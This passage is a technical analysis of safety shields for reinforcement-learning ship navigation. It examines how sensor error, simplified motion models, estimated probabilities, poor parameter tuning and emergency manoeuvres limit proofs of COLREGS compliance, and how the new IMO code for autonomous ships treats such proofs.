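A small measurement error can change which rule applies. Suppose another ship is 3 kilometres away, 6 degrees to the left of the ego vessel's bow. Its heading is 6 degrees off the opposite of the ego vessel's, so it will cross from left to right. Both ships sail at 5 metres per second. They are on a collision course, and the ego vessel must hold its course. If the ego vessel's sensors measure the deviation from opposite headings as 4 degrees instead of 6, none of the encounter predicates is true. The statechart then stays in "no conflict", and the agent may turn in any direction.

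The usual remedy is to give the shield bounds on the error and have it permit only actions that comply for every state within those bounds. In this example the ego vessel would hold its course, which is acceptable under either reading. But if the other ship is close to 5 degrees off in both bearing and heading, the encounter could be head-on, which requires a turn of at least 20 degrees, or a crossing in which the ego vessel must hold its course, so no action complies with both. Under Rule 14(c) of the COLREGS, a crew in doubt about whether an encounter is head-on must assume that it is. A formula for this doubt would have to refer to what the ego vessel can measure as well as to where the other ship really is.

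Measurement errors also enlarge the region in which the other ship might be. An error of 50 metres in position and 0.5 metres per second in speed adds 140 metres after 180 seconds. In the earlier head-on example, a correct manoeuvre cleared the emergency check by only about 50 metres, so with this error it would set off an emergency.

Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility-Aware Learning and Control for Safe USV Navigation under Perception Uncertainty*, study a harder case, in which the error bounds are wrong. A USV is an unmanned surface vehicle, here a simulated boat two metres long. The boat uses a Kalman filter to estimate where other boats are. This standard method combines noisy measurements and also estimates its own error. For three seconds in each test, the measurements arrive two seconds late and with ten times the usual error, but the filter still assumes the usual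 error.

Their method uses the mismatch in two ways. During training, a trust factor compares the filter's stated error with its actual error and gives less weight to experience from unreliable moments. During operation, a safety filter enlarges the danger zone around each boat according to the uncertainty and changes the agent's action if necessary. It also favours turning to starboard in head-on and give-way crossing encounters, but the safety condition can override this preference.

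Zhang and colleagues prove that when there is one other boat, the distance between the two boats never falls below a set minimum. The theorem assumes that every safe state has a suitable action and that each update of the estimate leaves the boat on the safe side of the boundary. The second assumption is most doubtful when a bad estimate is corrected, because the danger zone can suddenly move. With many boats, the program relaxes the safety conditions when it has to.

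In tests with three to six other boats, which sailed straight at constant speed, the new agent succeeded in 91.4% of episodes. Four other learned agents succeeded in 76.5% to 86.1%, but the new agent's lead over the best of them was not statistically significant. With ten other boats and the safety filter on, the success rate was 82.0%. The method makes the boat more robust to bad measurements, but it is far from a guarantee in dense traffic.

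### The ship's own motion

In the ship model, a turning rate takes effect as soon as the agent chooses it, but a real ship needs time to start turning. In the earlier crossing example, the sharper turn ended the collision course within one 40-second segment. With a ten-second delay, the ship would turn 31 degrees in that segment instead of 41. Its velocity relative to the other ship would then point 11.1 degrees to one side of that ship, less than the 11.8 degrees needed to end the collision course.

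The ships are still on a collision course after a manoeuvre that the program verified. The search stopped after one segment because the manoeuvre passed verification, so the shield also has no verified continuation ready.

Krasowski and colleagues acknowledge that this type of model considerably simplifies a ship's motion, and suggest a more detailed one that could include wind and waves. Even that model would not be exact, so the shield would also need a bound on the model's error and would have to check every path within that bound. Kochdumper and colleagues did this for their small car, using error bounds from recorded drives. For the ship, each manoeuvre would then need more clearance, and some turns that now pass the check would fail.

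### Does the model cover the other ship?

The proof holds only if the point model used in the emergency check covers what vessels really do. Krasowski and Althoff name reachset conformance as the way to choose the model's speed and acceleration limits.

To check conformance, a program starts the model from one moment of a recorded track, computes the region the vessel could reach, and tests whether the recorded positions stay inside it. If any position falls outside, the model's limits are too tight, and the program raises them until the model covers every track. Krasowski and Althoff give the limits they use but report no such test.

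The limits seem too tight when compared with the two ships that Krasowski and colleagues later simulated. The container ship is the same type as the ego vessel in the shield study, where its top speed was reduced to 9.5 metres per second.

| | Model of the other vessel | Container ship | Tanker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top speed | 10 m/s | 16.8 m/s | 7.0 m/s |
| Strongest acceleration | 0.045 m/s² | 0.24 m/s² | 0.013 m/s² |
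| Sideways acceleration in the tightest turn at usual speed | 0.045 m/s² | 0.25 m/s² | 0.055 m/s² |

Both ships can move outside the model's limits. After a minute in its tightest turn, the tanker is 98 metres from where it would have been on a straight course, while the model allows 81. The container ship is about 190 metres away after 40 seconds, while the model allows 36.

Crews rarely turn that hard, and the shield repeats its prediction every ten seconds, so leaving the region doesn't necessarily cause a collision. But the shield may detect an emergency late, and the proof includes no margin for that delay.

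Raising the acceleration limit to 0.06 metres per second squared would cover another ship making one of the ego vessel's ordinary turns, but it would also extend the predicted region after three minutes from 729 metres to more than 900 metres on each side. This increase is far larger than the 50 metres of clearance in the head-on example, so a correct give-way manoeuvre would set off the emergency check. The designer would have to start the give-way duty earlier or require larger turns.

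Even a model that covers every recorded track may not cover how the next ship moves, because the records contain mostly ordinary sailing. The prediction matters most when a crew does something unusual.

### When the probabilities are estimates

Probabilistic shields have a related problem, because designers usually estimate the probabilities by counting. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) replaces each estimated probability with an interval that contains the true value with high confidence. The shield then assumes the worst combination of values in these intervals.

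Suppose an action never led to an accident in any trial. A point estimate puts its risk at zero, however few trials there were. The intervals that Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use give these upper bounds:

| Trials without an accident | Point estimate | Upper bound at 95% confidence | Upper bound if 10,000 intervals must all hold at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0% | 3.6% | 12.1% |
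| 1,000 | 0% | 0.37% | 1.3% |
| 20,000 | 0% | 0.02% | 0.06% |

The last column is the relevant one for a shield, because its guarantee fails if any one of the intervals misses the true value.

To limit total risk, the shield gives the agent a budget, which is the highest acceptable probability of a violation. With each action, the agent assigns a budget to every state that could follow. The shield accepts the choice only if the average of these budgets, weighted by the probability of each state, stays within the current budget, even for the worst probabilities in the intervals.

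This declaration avoids the difficulty that Heck and colleagues illustrated with places A and B. An agent with a 50% limit may declare that it will use the full 50% in A and none in B, or the reverse, but it can't declare 50% for both. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy the shield permits is safe. If the shield uses the exact worst-case risks, the agent can also earn as much reward as the best safe policy for the whole set of intervals.

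The shield was tested on media streaming, a grid world and *Pac-Man*, with from 10 to 20,000 samples for each combination of state and action. It met the required safety level, while shields built on point estimates often fell below it when the number of samples was small or moderate. In one version of *Pac-Man*, small samples gave intervals so wide that no shield could meet the limit. Rewards rose with the number of samples. Each evaluation used only 15 episodes with three random seeds, so the measured safety rates are rough, but the proof doesn't depend on them.

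For traffic, sampling is the main obstacle. Even a coarse grid for two ships and one deadline has 140 billion states, and the method needs samples for each action in each state that matters for safety. The method also can't rule out an outcome just because it never occurred in the samples, so the designer has to know which outcomes are possible or assume that each possible outcome has at least some minimum probability. A crew's behaviour may also change with the weather, the watch or the other ship, in which case the samples describe conditions that no longer hold.

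### When no verified manoeuvre exists

Even if all five assumptions hold, the search may find no give-way manoeuvre. To prevent this, Krasowski and Althoff use hand-tuned parameters that suit their container ship.

The tanker shows how much the shield depends on its tuning. At its highest turning rate, 0.0078 radians per second, the tanker turns by 0.0078 × 40 = 0.312 radians, or 17.9 degrees, in the first 40-second segment, which falls short of the required 20. With unchanged parameters, the shield would therefore find no manoeuvre in any give-way encounter, and the tanker would sail on until the emergency controller took over. Segments of 45 seconds would barely fix this, and only at the highest turning rate, but the other deadlines would need checking too.

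Krasowski and Althoff suggest that theorem provers could help prove that a given set of parameters always leaves the ship a compliant manoeuvre. The proof would have to cover every combination of positions, headings and speeds at which an encounter can begin. Until someone completes it, the tests support the assumption that the ship always has a compliant action but do not prove it.

An engineer could get weaker evidence with less effort by running the search on millions of random encounters before the voyage. This test would have exposed the tanker's problem immediately, but it could still miss a rare encounter geometry.

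### The emergency manoeuvre

Krasowski and Althoff count everything their emergency controller does as compliant, but one of its maneuvers is open to dispute. Suppose a ship crosses from the left and fails to give way. The controller normally turns the ego vessel left, toward a point behind the other ship's stern. If the other crew belatedly obeys the crossing rule and turns right, both ships head for the same stretch of water.

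Under Rule 17(c), a stand-on vessel that acts before it has to should, if circumstances allow, not turn to port for a ship on its own port side. Once the vessel is obliged to act, the COLREGS don't specify a direction, but turning to port carries the same danger. A formula could include Rule 17(c), but the controller would then need a different manoeuvre for crossings from port, such as turning to starboard or slowing down.

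The tests couldn't reveal this weakness because the other ship always sailed almost straight ahead. Ten shielded agents each sailed the same 600 constructed encounters and had no collisions in the 6,000 voyages. Because the agents shared encounters, the voyages were not fully independent. If they had been, we could be 95% confident that the true collision rate was below 0.05% in such encounters, where the other ship never reacts.

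### Traffic that reacts

Real crews respond to what the ego vessel does. Krasowski and colleagues built the Intelligent Sailing Model to simulate ships that respond this way in tests. A ship controlled by this model checks whether it has a duty under the COLREGS. If a give-way duty lasts for the reaction time, the ship plans a detour. In a crossing, for example, it turns right by at least 45 degrees, passes behind the other ship, and resumes its route. A second program works out the acceleration and turning rate needed to follow this path. The model contains no neural network, so an expert can inspect and adjust each step.

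They ran it in the 2,000 encounters from the shield study, once with both ships reacting and once with the other ship sailing its original straight track.

| | Both ships react | Only one ship reacts |
|---|---|---|
| Container ship: collisions | 0% | 2.8% |
| Container ship: obeyed all four encounter rules | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Tanker: collisions | 0% | 4.1% |
| Tanker: obeyed all four encounter rules | 83.4% | 91.3% |

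In all the collisions, the reacting ship was the stand-on vessel. It held its course as the rules require, but the other ship didn't give way, and the model has no emergency manoeuvre. Krasowski and Althoff added their emergency rule for these encounters, where following the ordinary rules isn't enough because the other crew ignores them.

Many of the recorded violations happened without any danger of this kind. When both ships reacted, the tanker met the crossing rule in 89.1% of encounters. After Krasowski and colleagues lengthened the manoeuvre time by 15 seconds, without changing how the tanker sailed, the figure rose to 98%, and compliance with all the rules rose to 92%. The original evaluation used a manoeuvre time of 90 seconds, 20 more than the shield study. Ships differ in how fast they can turn, so a single deadline will always be too strict for some or too lax for others. The law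 instead requires action in good time, which a court can judge for each ship.

Krasowski and colleagues did not test the shielded agent in this traffic. It would probably need the emergency controller less often there, because a ship that had to give way would usually do so and release the ego vessel from its duty. A test with crews that react late or wrongly would be more informative, because the choice of emergency manoeuvre matters most with such crews.

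### What regulators ask for

A court examining a collision applies the convention, including its requirement of good seamanship, rather than a formula with a 130-second deadline. A proof of compliance can be evidence that a designer took care, but how much it counts depends on the rules for approving autonomous ships, which are new.

In May 2026, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted its first safety code for autonomous and remotely controlled ships. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), the code applies to cargo ships, took effect on 1 July 2026 and is not mandatory. It is goal-based, meaning it sets the result to achieve. Such ships should be as safe, secure and environmentally sound as conventional ships, and they must also comply with the existing mandatory conventions.

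That goal doesn't specify formal proof as the method. NUS Centre for International Law's *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* reports that an advanced draft of the code defined autonomous ships as those with systems "designed and proved" to work without human assistance. In a goal-based code, "proved" more naturally means demonstrated, for example in trials, than derived mathematically. A theorem about a simplified ship could support such a demonstration, but it couldn't replace evidence about sensors, engines and real crews.

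The code also leaves the master with overall responsibility for the ship at all times, even when not on board, according to PortCalls' *IMO adopts safety code for autonomous ships as AI tech advances* (2026). The master may therefore have to justify the result under Rule 2 when a shield forces the ship to hold its course or hands control to an emergency program. This is a reason to let the master override the shield, although the proof no longer covers the ship after an override.

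Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026) gives the timetable. A working group was due to start planning an experience-gathering phase in December 2026. Work on a mandatory version continues in 2028, with adoption planned by 1 July 2030 and entry into force on 1 January 2032. The mandatory code may become a new chapter of SOLAS, the convention on the safety of life at sea. A rule for encounters between three ships would belong in the COLREGS, a separate convention, so the mandatory code could enter into force while that rule is still missing.
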